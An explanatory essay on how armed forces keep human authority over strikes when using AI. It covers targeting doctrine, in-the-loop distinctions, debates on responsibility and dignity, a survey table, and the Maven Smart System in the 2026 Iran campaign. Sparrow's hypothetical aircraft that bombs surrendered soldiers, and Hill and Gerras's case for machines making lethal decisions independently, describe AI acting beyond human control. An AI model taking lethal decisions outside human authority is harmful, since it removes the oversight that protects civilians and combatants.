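# Human Authority over Lethal Force When Armed Forces Use AI

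## How a strike is decided and what roles a machine can have

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search surveillance data for possible targets, rank them and match them with aircraft and missiles. Officials usually add that a person still decides whether to attack. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, gave that assurance in a video message on 11 March 2026, less than two weeks into the US air campaign against Iran. He promised that "humans will always make final decisions" about which targets to hit, "what not to shoot" and when to fire. He said AI tools could do in seconds what used to take hours and sometimes days, but did not name the systems American forces used. Those forces had by then hit more than 5,500 targets, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*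 (2026).

He returned to the subject at a Pentagon briefing on 16 April, saying, "Humans are always in the loop in this process" (New Kerala, *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*, 2026). This assurance differs from the earlier one because a person can be "in" a process at any of its steps, whereas a final decision is a single act by someone with the power to take it. The difference matters because people, and now software, determine most of what a strike will be before anyone asks for permission to fire.

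### Who may order an attack

Engagement authority is the power to order or permit a particular attack. A named commander or operator holds it, and senior commanders keep or delegate it depending on what is at stake. A general might reserve every strike inside a city but let a destroyer's captain shoot down incoming missiles. Rules of engagement are orders from higher authority that state whom forces may attack, when, and within what limits. They can be stricter than the law of war but never more permissive. One set of rules might allow troops to attack any identified unit of an army that the government has declared hostile, require a second source before anyone fires on a truck, and forbid attacks on power stations without approval from the national government. A pilot with a lawful target in view can therefore lack permission to attack, either because the rules exclude the target or because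 the person with engagement authority has not approved the strike.

According to Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle*, analysts verify the intelligence, legal teams review the strike and commanders make the final decision. Analysts state what an object is, where it is and how good the evidence is. A military lawyer advises whether attacking it would be lawful and within the rules of engagement; in American practice, the lawyer neither approves the strike nor holds a formal veto. The commander with engagement authority weighs the analysts' assessment and the legal advice, and is accountable for the outcome. Each of them has far more time when a strike is planned days ahead than when the target may be gone in ten minutes.

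### A planned strike

US doctrine calls the two cases "deliberate" and "dynamic" targeting, and the US Air Force's *3-60 Summary of Key Changes* has a separate heading for each. Both follow a targeting cycle, or kill chain, which is the sequence of steps by which a military finds, selects, approves, strikes and assesses targets.

Suppose a commander wants to cut off an enemy brigade's supply of artillery shells. The commander first issues guidance on the intended effect, the priorities, and what forces must not attack. This guidance can rule out a whole class of targets, such as railway bridges that the commander's own army will need later.

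Analysts then look for places whose loss would have the desired effect, and settle on a warehouse. They build a folder on it with imagery, coordinates, evidence that it holds ammunition and a description of what is nearby. Other intelligence staff check their reasoning, and targeting staff compare the site with a no-strike list of hospitals, schools, places of worship and other protected places. If the warehouse passes, the staff submit a target nomination, which is a proposal to attack it. If the evidence is thin, they return the folder to the analysts or shelve it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual for this work was 230 pages long in 2016. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) highlights the manual's warning that careless target development can, in extreme cases, do strategic damage to the United States and its allies.

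Later steps can miss a mistake made at this step. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, list the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade among commanders' errors. American intelligence officers meant to nominate a Yugoslav arms-procurement office but identified the wrong building. The databases that should have revealed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address. People approved the strike, and the aircrew carried it out as ordered.

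Specialists called weaponeers next choose the bomb, fuse and aiming point for the warehouse, and staff estimate the likely harm to civilians. If the estimate is high, planners may choose a smaller bomb or a night strike, the decision may go to a more senior commander, or the strike may be abandoned. Planners also assign aircraft. The commander, with the lawyer's advice, then approves a ranked list of targets and can remove any of them. This approval is normally how engagement authority is exercised for a planned attack, and it often comes a day or more before the bomb falls. The headquarters turns the list into an air tasking order, which gives each unit its missions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco put the lead time for planning and coordinating aircraft and crews at 72 hours.

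The crew can still call off the attack if they cannot identify the building or if a bus has pulled up outside, and the headquarters can recall them. After the crew releases the weapon, little can stop it, though operators can divert some guided missiles in flight. Analysts then study images of the damage and recommend whether to strike again. A second strike needs separate approval.

### An urgent strike

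Suppose a drone's camera shows a mobile missile launcher leaving a tunnel. Joint US forces divide a strike on such a target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess.

In the "find" step, an analyst watching the video, or software scanning it, flags a long vehicle as a possible target. The report is dropped if a second look shows a fuel tanker. To "fix" the vehicle, analysts use other sensors to determine its exact position and identify it. Without an identification good enough for the rules of engagement, the strike stops. The drone crew then "track" the vehicle. If it disappears under a motorway bridge and three similar trucks come out the other side, the process starts again.

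The "target" step compresses most of the planning for the warehouse into a few minutes. Operations officers look for an armed aircraft already within reach, check for friendly troops, and estimate civilian harm. A lawyer advises, and the officer with engagement authority approves or rejects the strike. In the "engage" step, the aircrew receive the order, confirm that they are looking at the same vehicle, and fire. They or the headquarters can abort at any time before firing. Assessment follows, sometimes when a second launcher has already appeared on the screen.

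The US Army's brigades and divisions use a different sequence: decide, detect, deliver, assess. Jesse Crifasi, a retired army targeting officer, compares the two models in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. In the army's model, a commander first chooses which kinds of target are worth attacking and with what weapons, so even a hurried strike rests partly on judgments made before the target was detected.

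A commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, recommends making more of the judgments in advance in this way, when people have full information and no time pressure. It contrasts Operation Midnight Hammer, the American attack on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, whose kinetic phase lasted under an hour, with the 2026 campaign, which by Cooper's account hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. The advice suits a fixed target such as a buried enrichment plant. It helps less with the launcher, because a commander can decide in advance that launchers are worth attacking but cannot identify a particular vehicle as a launcher until it appears.

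### What a machine can do in the cycle

Software can take part in nearly every step. Crifasi assigns it target recognition, the pairing of weapons with targets and the reading of damage imagery, and argues that it should assist people, without replacing them, in checking the rules of engagement and weighing civilian harm. According to a CNN report carried by ABC 17 News, the law of war makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but does not explicitly limit where in the kill chain a military may use AI. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine that opens the way to wider use of AI in designating targets, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which draws on internal documents seen by Bloomberg.

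A decision-support system is software that gathers data and proposes targets or actions for a person to accept or reject. One example is the Maven Smart System, which the US military reportedly used against Iran. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe how such a system could help an officer who directs artillery and missiles for an army corps by reporting likely threats, indicating which to engage first, and suggesting the units best placed to do it. Their definition also includes work after the officer decides, such as writing the formatted order and sending it to the unit that will fire.

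The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sets out a separate scheme for weapons, which classifies them by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An example is a missile that steers itself to a ship the operator chose. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. The Brookings *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* reproduces the full US definition, which includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems of the 1980s could work this way, engaging incoming missiles and aircraft by themselves once operators switched on the automatic mode. The V2U, a Russian drone in use since February 2025, reportedly goes further and can find, choose and attack a target with no radio link to an operator.

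The line between the categories is less firm than the definitions suggest. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The swarm seems to be semi-autonomous because an operator has selected a specific group. But by the time it arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones now search the area for single tanks that may or may not have belonged to the formation, it is hard to say that a person selected those tanks. The directive does not specify how tightly bound a group must be.

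Orders and settings can also move a weapon from one category to another. Anduril, an American arms company, makes Altius drones that can carry out a whole mission by themselves, and advertises them as supervised by an operator. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision to engage or abort. Just Security concludes that the military reportedly operates what could be an autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. If so, the restraint depends partly on a procedure, which an armed force can change faster than it can replace a drone.

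### In, on and out of the loop

The more familiar terms describe the person's position. Someone *in* the loop must approve each attack. Someone *on* the loop can watch the system and stop it. Someone *out* of the loop can do neither once the system is running. Just Security roughly matches "in" to semi-autonomous weapons and "on" to supervised ones. The match is inexact because the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may approve a group of targets at once.

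Writers also use these terms loosely. Crifasi wants commanders to remain the final arbiters of lethal force and calls this "human-on-the-loop", though the usual term is "in the loop". Some legal scholars use "the loop" for an entire algorithmic decision-making process, as DiNapoli (2026) notes in *The End of the Loop*. In that sense, an analyst who checks imagery at the start of the cycle is in the loop even if nobody looks at the target again. Horowitz (2025) addresses the common misconception that US policy requires a human in the loop for every weapon in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The policy has no such requirement, so Cooper's April assurance went further than the policy requires.

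Even in its strict sense, "in the loop" does not specify how much a person knows about the target. Suppose that one night the officer with engagement authority over the launcher has followed the vehicle on live video for twenty minutes. She has heard the analyst explain why it cannot be a crane, and she knows that the farmhouse beside the road is empty because the drone crew watched the family leave. Another night she gets only coordinates, the word "launcher", a confidence score and a button to approve, with ninety seconds before the vehicle reaches a town. She is in the loop on both nights because nothing fires until she agrees, but on the second she cannot tell how old the image is, whether an analyst has looked at it, or who is in the farmhouse. An air-defence officer who is only on the loop, but who has watched the same stretch of sky since morning and knows every airliner due to cross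 it, may understand far more about what the next missile will hit than she does that night.

For weapon systems, the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires controls that trained operators can readily understand and that make clear which actions fall to the person and which to the system. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. But software that only proposes targets is not a weapon, so the directive's requirement need not cover the screen on which the officer reads that single line.

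## Why commanders say a person must decide whether to shoot

Other officers and governments have made promises like Cooper's, but in different terms. In 2021 General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, which plans the US Army's future weapons, said that a person had to take part in the decision whenever a weapon would have "a lethal effect against another human", according to Breaking Defense. The outlet called this official Pentagon policy, but Murray said only that his position fell within the policy, which does not require a person to approve each attack.

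He was willing to let machines fire at unmanned targets. If a hundred drones came in low while jamming American sensors, he doubted that anyone could make a hundred separate decisions in time, and he asked whether anyone needed to. But that exception only works if the machine correctly identifies the targets as unmanned. In 2003, Patriot batteries in automatic mode killed three American and British pilots by mistake.

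Three retired generals gave their views in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* (2026). David Deptula, who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, distinguished AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it. He said commanders and operators should keep "appropriate human judgment over the use of force", which is close to the wording of US policy. Like the policy, this standard doesn't specify whether a person must approve each shot. Ross Coffman, a former deputy commander of Army Futures Command, said that the United States was not replacing people with AI but that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran were trying to. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, talked mainly about data. His staff had too few analysts to process everything they collected, so he favours using AI to help select targets. The shortage of analysts is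 a reason to use AI, but it doesn't explain why a person should make the final decision.

Britain's Ministry of Defence promises less than Murray did. Its 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, but allows that involvement to consist of setting a weapon's limits in advance. In 2024, after *+972 Magazine* reported that Israel's military used a system called Lavender to list suspected militants in Gaza, the military replied that such systems were tools for analysts, who had to verify independently that each target was lawful. Intelligence officers who spoke to the magazine described much more cursory checks.

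These statements describe the person's place in the process more than they explain why a person should be there. The reasons come mostly from longer works by soldiers and philosophers, and they do not all support giving the person the same role.

### Someone must answer for a killing

A US Navy captain who is asleep in her cabin when her crew negligently causes a collision still loses her command. Filler uses this example in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) to argue that commanders are just as responsible for work they delegate to AI as for work they delegate to sailors. Almost two decades earlier, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that holding commanders responsible would stop being fair once weapons really chose their own targets.

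In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) argues that an army can fight justly only if someone can be held responsible for each death. He considers this the least an army owes its enemies, and thinks a dead soldier's family is entitled to know who decided to kill him and why. He imagines an aircraft run by a sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The system was working properly and had full information and a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge.

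The programmers deserve blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyer that the system could attack the wrong targets, and if the system learns from experience, it will do things they could not predict or control. Sparrow compares blaming them for those actions to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Sparrow accepts that the commander who sent the aircraft can be held responsible for the deaths it causes if the weapon is merely unpredictable, as weapons were when he wrote. An artillery officer likewise accepts the risk that shells will land off target, and answers for the deaths if they do. But if a machine makes its own choices, punishing the commander means punishing him for a decision he did not control.

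Sparrow argues that the machine itself cannot be held responsible, because punishment only makes sense for something that can suffer in a way that would make punishing it unjustly a serious wrong. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but do not understand enough to deserve punishment. Using such weapons would therefore be unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

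Philosophers call this problem the responsibility gap, and several have tried to close it. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already provides a way to assign responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a sufficiently senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, said in a 2013 report to the United Nations Human Rights Council that states could name the responsible person before using a weapon, fit the weapon with recording devices, and review the footage whenever it used lethal force.

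All of these proposals would give us someone to blame. Sparrow questioned whether the blame would be fair, and Filler's example of the sleeping captain suggests a partial answer. The navy removes her because she failed to build a crew that could act responsibly without her, which was within her control. Similarly, it is fair to blame a commander who sends out a system without first learning under what conditions it fails.

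On this view, accountability requires a named person who authorises the weapon's use and understands its limits, but it does not require anyone to approve each shot. An approval step can even weaken accountability if it lets senior leaders blame a junior officer for a recommendation she had no way to check. Filler warns of leaders who plead ignorance of the system while responsibility falls on their subordinates.

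Sparrow also described a case that is closer to today's targeting software than his bomber is. A pilot's display marks other aircraft as friend or foe based on an AI's analysis, and Sparrow asked whether the pilot is still responsible if the display is wrong. So he did not think that giving a person the final say was enough to settle who had made the decision.

### People read context that sensors miss

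In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls that about twenty hours in, radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He gave permission to fire. His men hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one with a bullet and the other with a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

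Although his story is about human error, Ramos would not let AI make the decision. He writes that AI might have changed the outcome by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions. Autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to misidentify. On a city street, a child crouching by the road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. A figure at a window might be hanging out washing or preparing to fire. Soldiers judge such scenes from behaviour and social cues, whereas a computer compares patterns of pixels with patterns it has learned. Ramos thinks more data and computing power will not remove this difference.

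The firefight gives his conclusion little support. An experienced leader was there and had several sources that agreed, and he still made the wrong decision. A machine working from the same reports might have made it too. The incident is better evidence for an independent check on what everyone already believes. Ramos's case for human judgment rests on the street scenes, and those favour leaving the decision to a soldier who can see the street. An officer in a distant headquarters who gets a cropped image and a label lacks much of the context that is supposed to make her judgment better than the machine's.

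Heyns was more divided in his United Nations report. He expected machines to struggle to recognise that a soldier was wounded or surrendering, or to tell a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes. But he also noted that a frightened soldier may shoot a stranger to save his own life, while a robot can move closer and fire only if someone fires at it. Whether people or machines judge better could differ between settings and change as the technology improves. An officer whose only reason for keeping the decision is that people judge better should be ready to give it up wherever tests show that the machine does.

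### A machine cannot grasp what it means to take a life

The argument from dignity applies even if machines make fewer mistakes than people. Heyns asked his readers to assume that autonomous weapons could obey the laws of war and would save lives on average, and then asked whether it would still be wrong to let them decide whom to kill. If it would, he wrote, no level of technical skill could justify using them, even against enemy soldiers, because a human being somewhere must make the decision and take responsibility for each death. Machines cannot do this because they have neither "morality" nor "mortality". He added that delegating the decision removes a moment of deliberation where one could have taken place.

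Heyns drew partly on the philosopher Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Asaro (2012) argues for an international ban in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* quotes his central claim that "we cannot accept an automated system making the decision to take a human life". He bases this claim on both law and morality. He argues that the rules on distinction, proportionality and military necessity already presuppose human judgment. According to Heyns, Asaro concludes that a killing is arbitrary if no person made the decision.

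Critics reply that ordinary weapons do not show the enemy much respect either. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, argued that autonomous weapons fail to convey respect for enemy fighters, or convey contempt. A response with almost the same title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), calls the contrast with accepted weapons illusory. The objection has force, because a soldier who dies under an artillery barrage was never an individual to the gunners who killed him. Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that a person at least decided to fire the barrage. But a person also decides to launch an autonomous weapon, so they have to explain why the later choice of target matters so much more. *Crimes of dispassion* looks partly at those who do the killing, and argues that autonomous weapons make killing more routine and so wear down their moral restraint.

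If Heyns and Asaro are right, most official assurances promise too little. A person who approves a set of coordinates in a few seconds, knowing nothing about who is there, has formally made the decision but has hardly taken on the burden of a death in the way Heyns describes.

### Soldiers and the public must trust the force

Soldiers have to trust AI enough to use it in combat, but not so much that they click "okay" on everything it recommends. Breaking Defense's report on Murray's remarks called this the hard part. Armed forces in democracies also need the public's trust, and a large survey gives some idea of what people will accept.

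For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,000 adults online in each of nine countries. The polling company Ipsos collected the answers between 28 January and 2 March 2026, so the survey had almost finished when the air campaign against Iran began. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The three that did not involve lethal force were studying satellite images for supply routes, recommending evacuation routes and steering drones that jam enemy communications. The other three were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attack options during a battle and operating a defence system that destroys enemy units "without human intervention". Respondents also said how far they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

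| Country | Identify air-strike targets | Suggest attack options | Destroy units without human intervention | Agree machines should never decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| US | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
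| Spain | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.41 | 5.40 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

Respondents in every country rated the autonomous system lowest of the six uses, which suggests that promises of human control address a real public worry. But its average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain. The last two columns seem inconsistent. Americans agreed strongly, at 6.05, that machines should never make such decisions alone, yet they rated a machine that does so 4.31 for appropriateness. The wording may explain part of this, since the question described a defensive system fighting enemy units on a battlefield. Respondents might have rated an attack in a city lower.

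General attitudes to AI predicted support better than moral objections did. Across all six uses, support was 0.45 points higher for each extra point of belief in AI's benefits to society, and 0.17 points higher for each extra point of willingness to use military force. Moral opposition to autonomous killing had almost no relationship with overall support. It was associated with lower support for the autonomous lethal system, but belief in AI's benefits predicted support for that system much more strongly.

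These averages may make the public look more permissive than it is, because they leave out respondents who rated none of the six uses, and people with stronger moral objections were more likely to be in that group. In France, 28.5 per cent of respondents said that they could not assess any of the uses, against 6.6 per cent in China. The survey is also limited as evidence about Cooper's promise, because its question about suggesting attack options did not mention anyone approving the attack, although Jungherr and colleagues class that use as "human-in-the-loop". The results therefore do not show how much public trust a general would gain from an approval step, or lose if the public learned that approvals took only seconds.

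### The cost of insisting on a person

People kill the wrong targets too, and some of the evidence for using machines comes from officers who want to keep a person in charge. Murray recalled that Cold War tank gunners counted as ready for battle once they could tell friend from foe on flash cards 80 per cent of the time. He said algorithms the army was testing were right about 98.8 per cent of the time. The two figures come from different tests, and a system that is 98.8 per cent accurate would still misidentify 12 vehicles in every 1,000. Even so, a commander who knew of such a gap would need a good reason to ignore the software. Murray wanted the software to make recommendations and the soldier to decide whether to fire.

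Filler argues that refusing a better tool is a moral choice that has victims too. If a commander could use a tightly constrained AI system that is more precise but less proven, and instead chooses a familiar human process that is slower and worse at telling targets apart, Filler thinks she has accepted avoidable deaths to keep her conscience clear. Heyns had reported a legal version of this argument, in which armies might have a duty to use machines that could comply with the laws of war better than people, much as some human rights groups want armies to use precision bombs where they have them.

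This argument is strong against rejecting AI altogether but weaker against keeping a person in the decision, because an army can often use the better sensor or classifier and still ask someone to approve the strike. But waiting for approval can itself get people killed, for instance when a missile will land before anyone can react. Filler writes that machines do not seek revenge but cannot recognise mercy either, and he does not conclude that they have better morals than soldiers. For very fast weapons, he would have people exercise judgment earlier, in testing and in the limits that a commander sets before use.

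Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, go much further in their essay *Beyond Belief*. They expect AI to surpass human commanders and think the United States should lead in building systems that make lethal decisions independently. They argue that people get tired, forget and become emotional, and will slow decisions down in a fast war. Officers, they predict, will then take risky shortcuts that undermine the system they are supposed to supervise. Hill and Gerras quote Frank Kendall, then secretary of the air force: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." Kendall did allow for people to supervise the AI.

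They propose to settle the matter by testing machines against the best human experts in simulated battles, and concede that proving the machines inferior could take decades and hundreds of billions of dollars. Such tests could show which side wins more often, but they could not answer Heyns's objection, because he had already granted for the sake of argument that the machines might perform better.

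### What rivals say and build

Hill and Gerras also argue that Russia and China will delegate more to machines whatever Americans prefer. Both countries have shrinking working-age populations, fear an American lead, and have rulers who may worry about coups and would like to depend less on soldiers. Sparrow similarly predicted in 2007 that once one country could field weapons that needed no human oversight, the others would have a powerful incentive to follow. This made him doubt that human approval would last, while Hill and Gerras see it as a reason for America to go first.

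Hill and Gerras infer these motives without citing any Chinese or Russian statement or programme. One of the motives could also have the opposite effect, because a ruler who fears losing control of his generals may be just as reluctant to give control to software he cannot inspect.

The public positions of China and Russia contradict Coffman's claim that they aim to replace people. Filler notes that a Chinese paper for the UN talks on conventional weapons says humans must remain responsible for military AI. China has also said that some autonomous weapons are unacceptable, but it defines these very narrowly, as indiscriminate killing machines that learn by themselves and that nobody can control or switch off. Coffman's example, a weapon that fires automatically when its AI sensor detects movement, would fall outside this definition if it had an off switch. Russia has told the same talks that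 people should keep control over autonomous weapons but that each state should decide how, and it opposes a new treaty.

Neither position shows what a country is building. Russia's V2U drone can reportedly choose a target without a radio link, which is better evidence for Coffman's claim than anything Russian diplomats have said. He named no weapon for China, North Korea or Iran. His example also applies to the United States more than he implied. Dean Korsak, a retired air force officer interviewed for the same Task & Purpose article, pointed out that the American military has long used landmines, which cannot tell friend from foe.

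### Whether a lawful strike is enough

Most of these disputes are about whether a strike using AI will be accurate and lawful, and whether someone will be responsible for it. The political theorist Elke Schwarz thinks this leaves out the main moral question. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), she objects that work on "responsible AI" concentrates on what a system needs to comply with the law, and argues that lawful acts can still be wrong. She would first ask whether what armed forces are doing now is likely to lead to a more violent future.

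Her objection draws on the Latin root of "responsibility", which means pledging something in return. She says being responsible means answering to other people, including those the force will hit, and treating them as human beings rather than data points. An officer can satisfy a lawyer and sign for a strike without doing this.

Schwarz's question is much harder to answer than a lawyer's, since nobody can observe how violent the future would have been without a particular system. But it addresses a harm that can occur even if a person makes every final decision, as promised. If software lets a headquarters propose ten times as many lawful targets, and an officer conscientiously approves each one, the war becomes far more destructive.

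## The Maven Smart System and the 2026 air campaign against Iran

The Maven Smart System is the American software that comes closest to multiplying targets in this way. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 so that algorithms could search drone video for vehicles and people. Google was an early partner but pulled out after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir built the system that headquarters use today. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about the project, compared the display to "Google Earth for war" in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. White dots cover a map, and each is labeled with its coordinates, its elevation, what is there, and whether it is friendly or hostile. A dot may be based on a satellite image from that morning or on a database entry that is years old.

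### From sensor report to firing order

Suppose an army corps is hunting for rocket launchers on the far side of a river. Maven starts by collecting whatever might reveal them: satellite and drone images, radar tracks, intelligence reports, and the positions of friendly units. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call this function *ingest* in their July 2026 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which lists six functions that define a decision-support system. The software updates the collection automatically. People decide beforehand which feeds and databases to connect, and anything they leave out is missing for everyone who works from Maven's map.

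Image-recognition software then marks long vehicles that look like launchers and compares each one with other reports from the same spot, such as a radar track of rockets rising from there an hour earlier. If the reports match, Maven can suggest the vehicle as a likely threat and rank it against the others. This is the second function, *generate*. Under normal procedure, an analyst has to confirm the identification and a targeting officer has to accept the suggestion before it becomes a target nomination. Both now start from the software's shortlist, so they may never see a launcher that the software missed.

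The staff work on the nomination through displays and workflows that they can design themselves, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call *enable*. A headquarters can run several steps at once or one after another. How a unit sets up its displays and workflows may therefore partly determine whether a lawyer sees the target before anyone picks a weapon, and whether a second analyst looks at it at all.

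Maven next suggests how to hit the launcher. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that these suggestions cover details from the fuel an attack needs to the munitions. An officer picks an option, and the commander with engagement authority approves or refuses the strike.

Approval sets off the fourth function, *automate*, the only step at which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's description of Maven explicitly requires "human approval". Maven sends the target's details and the firing order to the right artillery unit. It can do this through a direct link to the artillery's own command software, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco count separately as *interface*. Nobody has to retype the coordinates, which removes a common source of error but also a chance for a sergeant to notice that they look odd.

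After the strike, images and mission reports come back into the system. Software helps analysts assess the damage, but a person still has to decide whether to fire again. Through the last function, *share*, other headquarters can see the strike's result on their own maps.

Albergotti writes that officers do this work by clicking and dragging in a single program, and that it takes minutes instead of hours or days. Much of the time is saved before the approval, because staff no longer search, copy and compare by hand. The commander may spend as long on the decision as before, but fewer people have handled the file she relies on.

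### What language models added

None of these steps requires a chatbot. Project Maven was finding vehicles in video years before language models were useful to a headquarters. But by the start of the Iran campaign, Maven also included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, whose dispute with the Pentagon over military uses was already public. Albergotti reports that Claude scanned and summarised documents. *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War*, in International Business Times, reports that a Palantir product also lets officers query the data in ordinary language and simulate thousands of possible attacks.

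Other reports gave the model a bigger role. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites accounts in which Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. These accounts may describe the same work. If an officer asks which air-defence sites are most worth hitting tonight, and the model returns a ranked list from existing files, one observer will call that a summary and another will call it a set of suggested targets. It matters a good deal whether the model only reordered sites that analysts had already nominated or did the analysts' job by picking out new ones.

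Even a summary can influence the decision. An officer who reads a half-page summary instead of forty reports relies on the model to include the one report that mentions children. The model also cannot summarise reports in a database it cannot search, a problem that arose during the campaign against Iran.

### Twenty people in place of 2,000

The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, a headquarters that commands several divisions, first tried Maven in August 2020. The test did not go especially well, but the colonel who described it said it showed "the art of the possible". By 2022 the system was central to how the corps chose its targets. In 2025 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the Pentagon, said Maven had 20,000 active users. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that every American combatant command had licences by early 2026. In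 March, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg wrote that by the end of the fiscal year Maven would become a "program of record", a status that normally gives a system its own long-term funding.

Supporters usually explain this growth by pointing out that, using Maven in 2022, 20 people in the corps did targeting work that had needed 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This comparison measures how many people a headquarters needs to run its targeting cycle, and a hundredfold cut is enormous even if some of it comes from nineteen years of better computers and communications. It does not measure how many of the targets were correct, how long anyone looked at each one, or whether 20 people catch the mistakes that 2,000 would have caught. Many of those 2,000 spent their time moving information between systems, and nobody would miss that work. But some of them also knew a particular town or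 kind of building, and a smaller staff is less likely to include such people.

The comparison also comes from artillery and ground-launched missiles. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco chose air strike planning as a case study because nobody had yet achieved a similar saving there. They found that staff had recently still been assembling much of the prioritised target list in Excel and PowerPoint, that headquarters struggled to keep their versions consistent, and that a version error could kill civilians or friendly troops. They identified several newer Air Force tools, some of which use AI, but none that seemed to manage the whole cycle. The Iran campaign relied heavily on aircraft and cruise missiles, so the corps's figure is a poor guide to how many people checked the campaign's targets.

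Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells the software, has similarly claimed that AI let American forces strike more than twice as much per day in Iran as in earlier operations, with far fewer analysts. His claim is also about output and staffing.

### How fast the campaign went

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Cooper's running totals, together with the figure for the first month in O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, give these average rates:

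| Period from 28 February | Targets struck | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | more than 1,000 | 1.4 minutes |
| Just under 100 hours | nearly 2,000 | 3 minutes |
| To 11 March | more than 5,500 | 2.9 minutes |
| First month | 13,000 | 3.3 minutes |

After a much faster first day, the campaign averaged about one target every three minutes for a month.

The best-known figure comes from a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, in a lawsuit against Elon Musk's company xAI. The NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, had sued xAI under the Clean Air Act, alleging that it ran dozens of gas turbines at a data centre without permits. The government asked the court to dismiss the case, and Stanley's declaration described how much the military needed xAI's products. His main example, quoted in The Debrief (2026), was that Maven's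 "frontier workflows" had let the American military use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours. He called this a testament to the efficiency that the Grok Gov Model, a government version of xAI's chatbot, had made possible. Task & Purpose confirmed that the declaration was authentic.

Stanley's figure almost matches Cooper's count for the whole American campaign. Cooper cited nearly 2,000 targets and more than 2,000 munitions in under 100 hours, Israel National News reported. Stanley therefore seems to have credited Maven and Grok with nearly every American strike in that period. He was writing to persuade a judge that the military could not do without xAI, and he does not explain in the passage what Grok did for any one target. The Debrief's summary that Grok "fired" the missiles goes well beyond his sworn statement.

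Dividing 96 hours among 2,000 targets gives one target every 2.9 minutes. If 20 teams had shared the work and each had dealt with one target at a time, each team would have had about 58 minutes per target. Neither figure is a measured review time, so neither shows whether there was enough time to check the targets. The 20 teams are an assumption, since Stanley gave the number of targets and the hours but not the number of reviewers.

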